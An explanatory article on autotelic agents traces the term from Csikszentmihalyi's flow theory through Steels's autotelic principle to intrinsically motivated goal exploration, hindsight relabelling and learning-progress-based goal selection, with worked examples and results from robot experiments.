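# Autotelic agents: machines and language models that set their own goals

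## What an autotelic agent is and where the word comes from

An autotelic agent is a machine or program that generates its own goals, chooses which to pursue and learns to master them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). Psychologists used it for activities people do for their own sake. Roboticists borrowed it in the early 2000s, and machine learning researchers now use it for software that decides what to practise without a person specifying the task.

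For example, a program might control a simulated robot arm beside a table with a ball on it, without having been told what to do with the ball. The program picks a spot on the table, such as the far left corner, and makes getting the ball there its goal. It swings the arm, the ball rolls to the right, and the program measures the distance from the ball to the corner and records a failure. Then it adjusts its rule for moving the arm and tries again, with the same spot or another one. After thousands of attempts, it can put the ball almost anywhere within reach. No person chose any of the targets, but people did write the procedure that picks them and the test of success.

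Most of the vocabulary for such systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off. The agent is whatever takes the actions. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, the state, and picks an action, after which the world passes into a new state. A reward is a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the quantity that the agent tries to maximise from time *t* onward as

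R_t = Σ γ^(i−t) · R(s_(i−1), a_i, s_i), summed over all steps *i* from *t* on,

where *s* stands for states, *a* for actions, and γ for a discount factor above 0 and at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third of its face value.

In the ordinary version of this problem, an engineer writes the reward function R, and the agent receives the rewards but never sees the function. In a version with many goals, the engineer still lists the goals and writes a reward function for each. An autotelic agent chooses its own goals and does its own scoring. Colas and colleagues point out that one can often make an ordinary many-goal agent autotelic by moving the goal-generating process inside it, so the distinction depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary.

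A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, so it can write answers, plans and computer code. Its weights are the numbers on the connections between its units. Training changes these numbers, and they hold what the model has learned. In recent autotelic agents, a language model can serve as a policy, which reads the situation and the goal and writes the next action, or it can propose the goals. In many of these agents the weights stay frozen during the run, so whatever the agent keeps from its attempts has to be in the text it is reading, in files or in some other memory.

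### Activities that are their own reward

The earliest use of "autotelic" in the Oxford English Dictionary is from a 1901 dictionary of philosophy and psychology, according to Cliffipedia's *Autotelic (psychology)*, which also notes a use by T. S. Eliot in 1932. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the word to the study of motivation. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *What's in a game?*, he watched painters at work for his doctoral thesis and saw that they lost interest in a painting as soon as it was done and wanted to start another. He could not reconcile this with the behaviourist psychology of the day, which implied that the finished painting was the reward.

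His book *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975) addressed the question through studies of chess players, rock climbers, people dancing to rock music, and surgeons. He called what they described autotelic experience, and contrasted autotelic activities with "exotelic" ones, which people do for a reward. He also wrote about autotelic personalities, people who can enjoy almost anything they do. In team meetings, the researchers gradually started calling the experience "flow", a word they got from a poet and mountain climber they interviewed. According to University of Chicago Magazine, only nine of the 30 climbers consistently reported flow, and several dismissed the idea outright.

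On this theory, flow comes from a match between the difficulty of an activity and the skill of the person doing it. In his popular 1990 book *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi explains this with a boy named Alex who is learning tennis. At first Alex can barely hit the ball over the net, and since that is all he is trying to do, he enjoys it. With practice this becomes too easy and he gets bored, or he meets a better player, sees how much harder the game can be, and becomes anxious. To get back into flow, he can set himself a harder goal if he is bored, such as beating a slightly better opponent, but if he is anxious he has to improve. (In theory he could choose an easier goal, but it is hard to ignore a challenge once one knows about it.) Either way he ends up enjoying tennis at a higher level than before, until his growing skill upsets the match again.

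Alex sets himself a goal in this story, a detail that became important later. In the theory, though, the goal is a means of keeping the activity enjoyable. The challenge and skill that count are the ones the person perceives. Csikszentmihalyi warns against assuming that someone will have the right experience just because they are objectively engaged in the right kind of activity.

### Steels turns flow into a design rule

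Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher who directed Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, used the balance of challenge and skill to address a problem in robot learning. A robot that is to develop over a long period has to learn simple things before complicated ones. Designers usually imposed this order by simplifying the inputs at first, adding memory in stages, or rewarding the robot for touching an object before rewarding it for lifting one. These methods all need a trainer who knows the right order in advance. In 2004 Steels proposed that the system itself regulate how hard its tasks are, and he called this the autotelic principle.

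*Regulating the growth of complexity in developmental systems* (Steels, 2005), a patent application that Sony filed in 2003, describes the mechanism in detail. Each learning component has a list of challenge parameters, which are numbers between 0 and 1, where higher means harder. In one worked example, a component picks words for what a robot has to describe, such as a red ball next to a green box. It keeps a table of meanings and words with a score for each pair. Its challenge parameters include how many properties it has to express at once, how many words it may produce and how many alternative words it stores for one meaning. They all start low, so the component begins by expressing a single property.

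The system then alternates between two phases. In the operation phase the challenge parameters stay fixed while the component works and learns. It chooses a word, and if the listener understands, the score of that word goes up and the scores of its rivals go down. At its simplest, the measure of performance for a parameter is

m = 1 − |p − a|,

where *p* is the level that the parameter demands and *a* the level that the component actually reached. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the component registers a failure and draws up a list of possible repairs, such as storing a new word or taking more memory. It strikes out repairs that have already failed on the same input, carries out one of those that remain, and runs the same input again, a repetition that Steels found to speed up development considerably. The formula is symmetrical: a component that overshoots the demand by 0.2 scores exactly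 as badly as one that falls short by 0.2. It measures fit between challenge and skill, which is the quantity flow theory cares about, and not excellence.

The shake-up phase begins when performance and skill have both stopped changing. If performance has settled far below the demand, the component is in what Steels calls the A-state, for anxiety. The system returns to the previous settings if those worked better, then either lowers a challenge parameter or signals the components that feed into this one to simplify their output. If performance is steadily high, the component is in the B-state, for boredom, and the system raises a parameter, for example increasing the number of properties to express from one to two. Then the operation phase starts again. Steels advises changing one parameter at a time and reports that this worked better in experiments than drastic change. The system is designed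 never to settle, because any stable state triggers another change of settings.

In this mechanism, "anxiety" and "boredom" are names for the two sides of a numerical comparison, not feelings. In *The Architecture of Flow*, an essay on education, Steels describes flow as an emergent side effect of the model with no causal role. He also calls for an agent a little closer to the psychology. It would track the quality of its experience, computed from challenge and skill relative to its own past averages, and would sometimes prefer an action with less practical use because it balances challenge and skill better.

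Cornudella and Poibeau (2015), in *Language Emergence in a Population of Artificial Agents*, tested the rule on ten simulated agents that had to invent a shared language from scratch. Two agents at a time looked at a scene with two objects; one named something in it and the other had to work out what. At the first of four levels of challenge, an agent named only the type of object, such as a chair or a table. The next two levels added colour and shape, and at the fourth the agent could also express the spatial relation between the objects. Each agent kept a confidence score for each level and moved up when the score reached its maximum. Averaged over ten runs, the population mastered the first level after about 2,000 interactions, the second and third after about 5,500, and the fourth by about 9,000. Success in communication dipped each time agents began to move up, then recovered.

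The agents needed a long record of success before they moved. In a follow-up on colour words, *The Role of Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial Language Emergence* (Cornudella, Poibeau and van Trijp, 2016), each success adds 0.005 to an agent's confidence. Each failure subtracts 0.02, or as little as 0.005 if the agent's own components performed well. Without that reduction, an agent must succeed more than four times in five for its confidence to rise. Even an unbroken run of successes takes 200 interactions to raise it from 0 to 1, the value that counts as boredom.

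The 2015 experiment shows that agents can set their own pace through increasing levels of difficulty. It cannot show that self-pacing is better, because it had no comparison group whose pace an experimenter set. The abstract of *How Intrinsic Motivation can Speed Up Language Emergence* does claim that agents move faster from one phase of learning to the next. In the 2015 study, the experimenters also defined the levels, so an agent could decide when to attempt level three but could not invent a level five. Steels's principle gives a machine control over how difficult its activity is, but not full control over what the activity is.

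### Curiosity and competence

Meanwhile, other roboticists were trying to build intrinsic motivation without relying on the idea of flow. Intrinsic motivation is a drive that comes from the activity or from learning itself, not from an outside reward. By 2008 there were enough different attempts that Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* sorted them into families, two of which matter here.

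In knowledge-based motivation, the agent has a model that predicts what it will sense next, and its reward depends on how the prediction compares with what happens. In the simplest version, the reward is proportional to the error, r = C · E, where E is the distance between the predicted event and the actual one and C is a constant, so the agent seeks out surprises. Other versions reward novelty or improvement in the predictions. The robot in Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* is rewarded for improvement. It first spends its time in situations that are easy to learn, then moves on to harder ones, and avoids those in which there is nothing to learn.

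Competence-based motivation is about control. The agent sets itself a goal, which for Oudeyer and Kaplan is some configuration of what it senses and does. It tries to reach the goal within a time limit, and its reward depends on how far the result is from the goal. The robot arm and its ball are an example. The crudest version gives the largest reward for the goals at which the agent is worst, which drives it toward whatever is hardest. Oudeyer and Kaplan thought this a poor model of flow and preferred to reward goals on which the agent is improving quickly. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study from outside robotics proper, describes models of this kind as estimating the agent's probability of achieving a goal and deriving the motivation from that estimate.

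The two families of motivation can produce very different behaviour because the ability to predict something is only loosely connected to the ability to change it. A person with a tide table knows when the water will reach the steps but can't stop it. A cyclist may steer well without being able to say how the bicycle will respond to a given push. In practice, each kind of motivation can support the other. For example, an agent that pursues goals throughout its environment also gathers data from which it can learn to predict.

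Colas and colleagues applied the word "autotelic" to competence-based agents, which they define as intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. A robot driven only by curiosity does not qualify, because it does not represent an outcome that it is trying to reach. A robot that can pursue many different goals does not qualify either if an engineer supplies all of them. Colas and colleagues define a goal, roughly, as a description of an outcome and a way to score it, so an agent that generates goals has to produce both.

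### Two meanings that can come apart

Between 1975 and 2020, the meaning of "autotelic" shifted from "an end in itself" to "self-generated ends", or from why someone does a thing to where the goal came from. Alex, who plays tennis for pleasure and chooses a slightly better opponent, is autotelic in both senses. This overlap may be why the shift has attracted so little comment.

Homework separates them. In one of the cases that Oudeyer and Kaplan discuss, a child does a mathematics assignment for the fun of it. The teacher chose the task and the child enjoys it for its own sake, so the activity is autotelic in Csikszentmihalyi's sense although the child did not generate the goal. In another case the child works hard because the homework will help toward a job he dreams of. Nobody imposed that ambition on him. But he does the homework for what it leads to, and he may dislike every minute. Adults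 at work give a similar picture. When Csikszentmihalyi paged people at random moments and asked what they were doing and how they felt, they were most likely to be in flow on the job, University of Chicago Magazine reports, and jobs consist largely of tasks that other people set. (The same people said they preferred leisure.)

When applied to machines, the word moves further from its older sense. The program that moves the ball generates targets, scores itself and improves, but it doesn't have to enjoy anything to do this. Steels subtitled one of his 2004 papers "Robots that have fun", but fun in his design corresponds to a number that is high when *p* and *a* are close. An engineering definition of "autotelic" does not depend on whether a machine could have experiences.

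Colas and colleagues keep part of the older sense in their definition with the words "intrinsically motivated", which are more demanding than they look. Oudeyer and Kaplan insist that intrinsic does not mean internal. Hunger is internal, since the body produces it, but a search for food serves a bodily need and so is not intrinsically motivated. By the same reasoning, a robot that sets itself the goal of reaching the charger because its battery is low does not meet the definition, even though it generated its own goal and computed its own reward. A language model that writes itself a task, completes it and retains nothing from the attempt does not meet it either, because the definition also requires learning to master the goal.

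## How an agent sets, attempts and scores its own goals

Colas and colleagues write the two parts of a goal, the description of an outcome and the way to score it, as a pair

g = (z_g, R_g),

where z_g is a compact representation of the outcome, usually a short list of numbers, and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which takes what happened and returns a score. For the ball on the table, z_g could be the coordinates of the far left corner, and R_g a rule that gives 1 if the ball ends up within five centimetres of them and 0 otherwise. Agents rarely store a separate function for every goal. They have one function, R_G(· | z_g), and a different z_g turns it into the rule for a different goal.

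Without R_g, "ball in the far left corner" is an incomplete goal. It doesn't specify how close the ball must get to the corner, or whether it has to stop there or may roll through. An agent could feed the description into its policy and act on it, but it could not tell a good attempt from a bad one, so it would have nothing to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) chose different tolerances for different tasks: a simulated robot arm had to push a box to within 7 cm of the target, but was allowed 20 cm for a puck that it had to slide beyond its own reach.

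The scoring rule can also change what the goal is about. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a wheeled robot that pushes a ball around a walled space. Its goals have the form (d_g, α, β), with the score

R_g = α · exp(−‖d_g − d_1‖²) + β · d_2 + (1 − α − β) · exp(−d_3²).

Here d_g is the ball displacement the robot aims for, d_1 the displacement it achieved, d_2 its smallest distance from the walls during the attempt, and d_3 the energy it used. The goal ([1, 1], 0.5, 0) is to move the ball by [1, 1] while saving energy. The goal ([1, 1], 0, 1) has the same target displacement, but α is zero, so the ball's movement doesn't affect the score and the robot only tries to stay away from the walls.

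### The loop, step by step

Forestier and colleagues call the procedure that uses such goals an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. It has six steps, though versions differ in the order of some operations.

1. Generate. The agent starts from its goal space, the set of all goals it is able to represent, and in some designs also from a memory of past outcomes. It produces candidate goals, each with a scoring rule attached.
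2. Select. Given the candidates, the starting situation and often a record of how earlier goals went, the agent settles on one goal. The simplest rule is a random draw, and many agents favour goals on which they have been improving.
3. Attempt. The goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and z_g and returns an action, again and again until a time limit. The result is a trajectory, the full record of states and actions.
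4. Score. R_g takes the trajectory and returns a number for how well it achieved the goal.
5. Relabel in hindsight. The agent takes the same trajectory, finds a goal that it did achieve, and scores it again under that goal. This adds training examples in which the actions are the same but z_g and the score are new.
6. Update. A learning algorithm takes the original and relabelled examples and adjusts the policy. Some agents also revise the selection rule, the scorer or the goal space at this point.

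Suppose the ball starts in the middle of the table, at (0, 0) in centimetres, and an attempt succeeds if the ball stops within 5 cm of the target. The policy in this example stores past attempts. For each new goal, it finds the movement whose result came closest to that goal and repeats it with a small random change.

On the first turn the agent draws the target (−30, 40). Its memory is empty, so it swings the arm at random. The ball stops at (20, 30), about 51 cm from the target, and the attempt scores 0. The agent then relabels the attempt with (20, 30) as the target. The same swing now scores 1, and the agent stores it as a way to send the ball there.

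On the second turn, the agent draws the target (25, 34). The closest result in its memory is from the swing that just failed, which left the ball 6.4 cm from this new target, slightly too far to count as a success. The agent repeats that swing with a small change, and the ball stops at (24, 32), about 2 cm from the target, for a score of 1. The agent still has not found a swing that sends the ball to the far left, but relabelling made the failed swing useful for a different goal. Without relabelling, its memory would have shown only that the swing does not send the ball to the far left.

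### Learning from misses

Relabelling matters most when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent gets the same score for every attempt short of success. Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle in which the agent has to turn one random string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. It receives −1 at every step until the strings match. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never succeed. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

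They then gave a simulated robot arm three tasks with only success or failure as feedback: pushing a box across a table, sliding a puck to a distant target, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The experimenters supplied the goals, so the arm was not autotelic, but relabelling works the same way wherever the goals come from. The best substitute goals were states that the arm reached later in the same attempt, four or eight for each recorded step. Above eight, performance fell because the original examples made up too little of the training data.

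The method is valid because a goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them. The swing sends the ball to the right whatever the agent was aiming for. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. The agent also needs a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions, since the ball's position is itself a possible goal. When goals are sentences, the agent needs a description of what happened.

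Researchers are still building on the technique. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes it as effectively turning a sparse reward problem into a dense one. I would be more careful about applying that description to goals far from anything the agent does by accident, such as the lifting task.

Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train a policy for this task until they started half of the practice attempts with the box already in the gripper. An arm that never lifts the box produces no relabelled examples of a lifted box. They later found that the arm could learn without this help if some of the targets were on the table.

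### Positions, images, relations and sentences

How an agent represents its goals determines both which goals it can pursue and how it can tell whether it has reached them. The main types of representation in the survey by Colas and colleagues compare as follows.

| Representation | Example | What it can express | How the agent scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | The ball at given coordinates | Exact values of the features that the designer chose to measure | Distance to the target, or success below a threshold |
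| Image | A picture of the ball in the corner | Anything visible, with no list of objects | Distance between compressed codes of two images, or a learned measure |
| Object relations | One block on top of another | Any arrangement in which the relations hold | A check that the relations match |
| Sentence | "Grow any blue object" | Categories, relations and sequences | Often a learned classifier that answers yes or no |

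Target states are the easiest goals to score. The reward can be −α · D(φ(s), z_g), where φ(s) is the measured features of state *s*, z_g is the target values of those features, D is a distance and α is a positive constant. This reward rises steadily as, for example, a ball approaches its target position. But the agent can't aim for goals that depend on features φ leaves out.

Using images as goals removes the need to list features in advance, but an image can specify more than the goal requires. A picture of the ball in the corner also shows where the arm is. Agents usually compress images into short codes with a neural network and compare the codes. Two situations can have similar codes even when it takes many steps to get from one to the other, such as two spots on either side of a wall. Some systems therefore learn a distance that reflects the number of steps between states.

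A goal expressed as a relation or a sentence can cover many states. In one system that Colas and colleagues describe, goals combine relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", and their negations. The scoring is exact, but the designer has to define each relation. Sentences are more flexible, but an agent may have to learn what they mean from examples, and then its scorer can be wrong.

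Most of these goals concern a single moment. Colas and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning agents in their survey nearly always judged goals from a single state, which is not enough to judge a goal like "jump twice". Forestier and colleagues instead let the scoring function take the whole trajectory, which allows goals such as moving as fast as possible while keeping to a certain pattern of leg movements.

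### A humanoid robot with two joysticks

The most thorough test of the loop on a physical robot is in the journal version of the 2017 paper, by Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022). A 3D-printed humanoid torso sat in front of two joysticks and could move its left arm, which had four joints. The left joystick did nothing, and the right one controlled a toy robot that could hit a tennis ball in an arena. The ball turned on a light when it moved fast and triggered a sound when it touched the border. Nobody told the humanoid which objects it could use as tools.

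The robot had a separate goal space for each of 15 objects, counting its hand, the light and the sound. A goal was a target trajectory for one object. To attempt it, the robot looked up the past movement whose result was closest to the goal and varied that movement. The score was the negative distance between the target trajectory and the actual one. Eight of the objects were distractors that the arm could not affect. Two were other toy robots that moved at random, and six were static things such as a lamp and an out-of-reach button. The whole program could run the experiment's 20,000 attempts on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobbyist computer.

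Forestier and colleagues compared six ways of choosing what to do. They divided the space of possible outcomes for each object into cells and counted the percentage that each robot reached. These are the medians:

| Object | Random movements | Ball goals only | One combined goal space | Random object | Object with most learning progress | Hand-designed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 24 | 19 | 21 | 24 | 23 | 22 |
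| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Toy robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Robots that only ever tried to move the ball had a median of zero for the ball. Until the ball first moves, every attempt at a ball goal fails in the same way, so nothing steers the robot towards the joystick. Robots that pursued goals for other objects worked up to the ball in stages. Random arm movements moved the left joystick 2.9% of the time, practising with the left joystick moved the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and practising with the right one moved the toy robot in 23% of attempts.

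The poor results of the combined goal space, in which every goal specifies what all the objects should do at once, are harder to interpret, because the robots with separate goal spaces also varied their movements in a way that the others did not. They left a movement unchanged until the target object began to move, so that a robot that had learned to reach a joystick would not miss it on the next attempt. In a simulated version with a stick as the tool, agents with separate goal spaces covered a median of 62% of the stick's positions with this kind of variation but only 13% without it, hardly better than the 11% for a combined space. Most of the advantage in the simulation seems to come from the variation, although the variation depends on knowing which object the goal is about.

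Coverage is also a weak measure of skill because it records where the ball ended up, not whether the robot could put it there on demand. Forestier and colleagues tested this ability in a third environment, built in the video game Minecraft, where an agent had to find a pickaxe and break through blocks to reach a cart. When they set 1,000 target positions for the cart, agents guided by learning progress reached a median of 11%. Agents that chose objects at random reached 9%, and those that had practised only with the cart reached none.

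### Where the loop breaks

An agent does not know in advance which of its goals are possible. The wheeled robot can draw a goal of moving the ball by (100, 100) when the ball can only move within a 10-by-10 square. If the humanoid chose evenly among its 15 objects, it would spend more than half its attempts on objects it cannot affect. Relabelling lets the agent learn something from these attempts, because an arm reaching for the lamp may knock a joystick. But relabelling can mislead the agent when objects move by themselves. If a distractor drifts left while the arm is waving, the agent records the wave as a way to move the distractor left.

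Other goals are trivial. If the ball is already at the target, every action succeeds and the agent learns nothing about moving it. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded such goals when drawing new ones, but relabelling can bring them back. When a swing misses the ball, relabelling can make the ball's unchanged position the goal and count the miss as a success.

A wrong scorer does more damage, since the agent uses it for both the original and the relabelled examples. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced their success-or-failure reward with several based on the distance between the object and the target. The arm then failed all three tasks, even with relabelling. They suggest that these rewards differed too much from the actual condition for success and punished the arm for moving the box the wrong way. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. The experimenters noticed because they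 had a separate test of success. An agent that relies entirely on its own scorer has no such test, so it can rate itself as highly competent while learning the wrong thing.

The last limit is the goal space. Forestier and colleagues gave their robot an object tracker and hand-made spaces for representing goals, so it could choose a new path for the joystick but could not set a goal about anything the tracker did not follow. This was normal for the field. Of the 27 autotelic systems that Colas and colleagues classify, 12 use a representation and a scorer that engineers built, nine learn at least part of the representation, and only six learn both.

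*Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) replaces the engineer's goal representation with one that the agent learns from observations. This helps less than one might expect, because a goal space learned from past outcomes mostly yields goals that resemble them. Colas and colleagues found one system, IMAGINE, that offers a way around this limit. It makes up new goals by recombining parts of sentences it already knows.

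## Learning progress as the signal for choosing what to practise

An agent that picks its goals at random wastes attempts when many of those goals are impossible. Many autotelic agents, including one version of the humanoid with the two joysticks, instead favour goals on which they are improving. Researchers call this improvement "learning progress".

### Why novelty, error and difficulty mislead

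An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck on things that are always new. Leaves moving in the wind never form the same pattern twice, so a novelty-seeking robot could watch a tree indefinitely without learning anything it can use.

Seeking out prediction error has the same weakness. It works well if every error comes from something the agent has yet to learn, but it can go badly on a real robot. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need exact measurements of its body and the wall to predict it. Its error therefore stays high, and it keeps running into the wall.

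An agent that favours the goals it fails most often will favour impossible ones, because it always fails those. It could instead favour goals that it reaches about half the time, an idea related to the rewards that some language models get for proposing solvable tasks. That excludes both impossible goals and mastered ones. But the agent could then favour making a tossed coin land heads, which it will achieve about half the time however much it practises.

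The agent's performance doesn't change in any of these cases. The bounce remains unpredictable, and the success rate stays at zero for the impossible goal and at one half for the coin. An agent can avoid all of them by checking whether its performance is changing.

### The formula and a worked example

Competence, C(g), is the agent's probability of reaching goal *g*. Learning progress is the change in competence over recent practice:

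LP(g) = C_now(g) − C_before(g).

Ideally, the agent would know how much it is about to improve. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines progress as competence after some further practice minus competence now. Nobody can compute that future value for every goal, so the paper uses past progress as a heuristic substitute. According to *The Curious U*, a paper on theories of curiosity, researchers first proposed learning progress as a practical device for artificial agents, and only later showed that it is optimal under specific assumptions.

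The most common version for goals takes the absolute value, |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|, so that a loss of competence counts as much as a gain. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, turn this into a selection rule. With *N* options and a share ε of random exploration, the probability of choosing option *g* is

p(g) = ε · 1/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(g)| / Σ |LP(h)|,

where the sum runs over all the options *h*.

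Suppose the agent with the ball on the table has three goals. Its competence at rolling the ball to the near edge rises from 0.95 to 0.96, and its competence at rolling it to the far corner rises from 0.20 to 0.45. It has also tried to hit a lamp that is out of reach, and its competence at that stays at 0. The absolute changes are 0.01, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.26. With ε at 0.2, random exploration gives each goal 6.7% of the attempts. The far corner gets another 0.8 × 0.25/0.26, or 77%, and the near edge another 3%.

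Suppose this practice on the far corner makes the agent worse at the near edge. Its competence there falls from 0.96 to 0.66, while the far corner improves from 0.45 to 0.55. The absolute changes are now 0.30, 0.10 and 0, so most of the practice goes back to the near edge.

| Goal | First change in competence | Share of attempts | Next change in competence | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
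| Near edge | 0.95 to 0.96 | 10% | 0.96 to 0.66 | 67% |
| Far corner | 0.20 to 0.45 | 84% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 27% |
| Lamp | 0 to 0 | 7% | 0 to 0 | 7% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Without the absolute value, progress on the near edge would be negative. If the agent treated that as zero, it would give the near edge only 7% of its attempts and the far corner 87%, and it might keep forgetting.

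The agent can't know that the 7% for the lamp is wasted, because a goal it will never reach and a goal it has not reached yet both have a competence of 0 and no progress. It can tell them apart only by occasionally trying goals at random. The absolute value also misses some kinds of forgetting. If competence at the near edge settled at 0.66, the next comparison would show no change, and the agent would stop prioritising a skill it had only partly kept.

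Some researchers keep the sign of learning progress. For example, a 2024 review of curiosity research by Francesco Poli and co-authors defined progress as a fall in prediction errors, which makes it negative when errors rise. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, object that this would steer an agent away from a task when the task has changed or the agent has started to forget it. They point to an experiment in which people gave exploratory responses 5% of the time while a task was stable and 40% of the time three or four trials after it changed. They also acknowledge that there is no standard formula for progress. Different studies use prediction errors, percentages of correct answers, competence at goals, or the precision of an internal model.

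I find the argument for the absolute value convincing, but it has a drawback that they don't discuss. Taking the absolute value makes every random rise or fall in measured competence count as progress, whereas signed changes would cancel out over time. If an agent compares two batches of 20 coin tosses, the proportion of heads will differ by about 0.125 on average, which is half the real improvement on the far corner. The lamp doesn't have this problem, because the agent always fails at it and so its measured competence never varies.

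### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the system in the 2007 paper, follows progress in prediction, not progress on goals.

Earlier systems had measured this progress by comparing the robot's current prediction error with its error a short while before, even if it had been doing something different then. Oudeyer and colleagues saw that if a robot stops trying to predict how a person will react to a sound and turns to something easier, its error drops although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for such drops will keep switching between activities instead of concentrating on any of them.

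Their solution was to compare like with like. The robot stores every experience as a point in a space whose dimensions are its sensor readings and motor settings. At first this space is a single region. When a region contains too many points, the system cuts it in two along whichever dimension makes the outcomes within each part most alike. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, and its progress is

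LP = average error before − average error now,

where each average covers about 25 predictions and the two are about 15 predictions apart. To choose an action, the robot generates some candidates, finds the region that each belongs to, and usually takes the one whose region has the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random.

They first tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. At some sound frequencies, the toy moved randomly. At others it jumped to the robot, so the distance between them was always about zero. At the remaining frequencies it stood still, so the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels. The robot started without any of this information. After about 250 actions it concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, because their effect was the easiest to learn. It then moved on to the sounds that made the toy stand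 still. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement.

Over 100 runs, robots that followed progress learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than robots that acted at random. The random robots were ahead at first, because a third of their actions already fell in the useful range while the robots that followed progress were still practising in the easy one. A robot that sought the largest errors spent time on the random movements and also learned more slowly than those that followed progress.

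The physical robot experiment placed an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite. Five numbers controlled these movements. Three sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. One toy was good for biting and another for bashing. Each run took most of a day.

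In the run described in detail, the robot began with random actions and then spent a while looking around. Next it bit in all directions, whether or not there was anything to bite, and then bashed in the same way. After a period of looking closely at one object, it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the toy it could bash.

To see how typical this was, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran 200 simulated experiments. The full sequence, with looking first and undirected biting and bashing before directed biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of them. Every simulated robot went through a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% went through a period of successful bashing.

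The designers did not give the robot the task of biting or bashing anything, but they supplied both movements and a sensor for the result of each. They also let the toys come to rest between actions so that the robot had less to learn. The robot bit the toy because its predictions about biting were improving, not because biting was a goal. Once it could predict what a bite would do, it had no more reason to bite, even if it still missed often.

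### From progress in prediction to progress on goals

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) applied the same idea to goals with an algorithm called SAGG-RIAC. It divides a continuous space of goals, such as positions for a robot's hand, into smaller and smaller regions and concentrates on those where the robot's competence is changing most. This is practical when a few numbers can describe a goal, but becomes difficult when a goal requires many numbers.

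CURIOUS, the system behind the selection rule above, applied progress on goals to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. CURIOUS controls a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes. The arm has four kinds of goal: reaching a point in the air, pushing a cube to a point on the table, placing a cube at a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. A single network is the goal-conditioned policy for all four.

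About one attempt in ten is a self-test, in which the arm uses its current policy without the random variation it adds when exploring. The agent estimates its competence at each kind of goal as the share of recent self-tests that succeeded, and its progress as the difference between this share and the previous one. It uses the selection rule to choose a kind of goal, then draws a target at random.

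Progress also determines what the agent learns from its memory. If the rule assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three kinds of goal, then 60% of the examples in the next round of training are for the first kind. Many of these come from attempts at other goals, which the agent relabels in hindsight.

In one run that Colas and colleagues plot, the arm learned to reach, then to push, and then to place and stack. After about 80,000 attempts, it got worse at placing cubes for no obvious reason. Such drops are common when a single network learns several skills. Absolute progress measures the size of a change in performance, whether up or down, so the drop raised it and the agent went back to practising placement.

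In a controlled test, agents had three kinds of goal that involved the gripper or one cube, and a fourth that involved pushing a second cube. Partway through training, the experimenters made the arm perceive the second cube slightly to one side of its true position. Averaged over ten runs, agents guided by progress took 43,000 attempts to recover 95% of their earlier performance, and agents that chose at random took 78,000. The experiment did not include agents guided by signed progress, so it does not show how much of this advantage came from using the absolute value.

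The experimenters also added impossible goals, which involved pushing cubes that were out of reach and moved randomly. With seven impossible kinds of goal and four achievable ones, an agent that chooses at random spends 64% of its attempts on impossible goals. The progress-guided agents' lead grew as the experimenters increased the number of impossible kinds from zero to four to seven.

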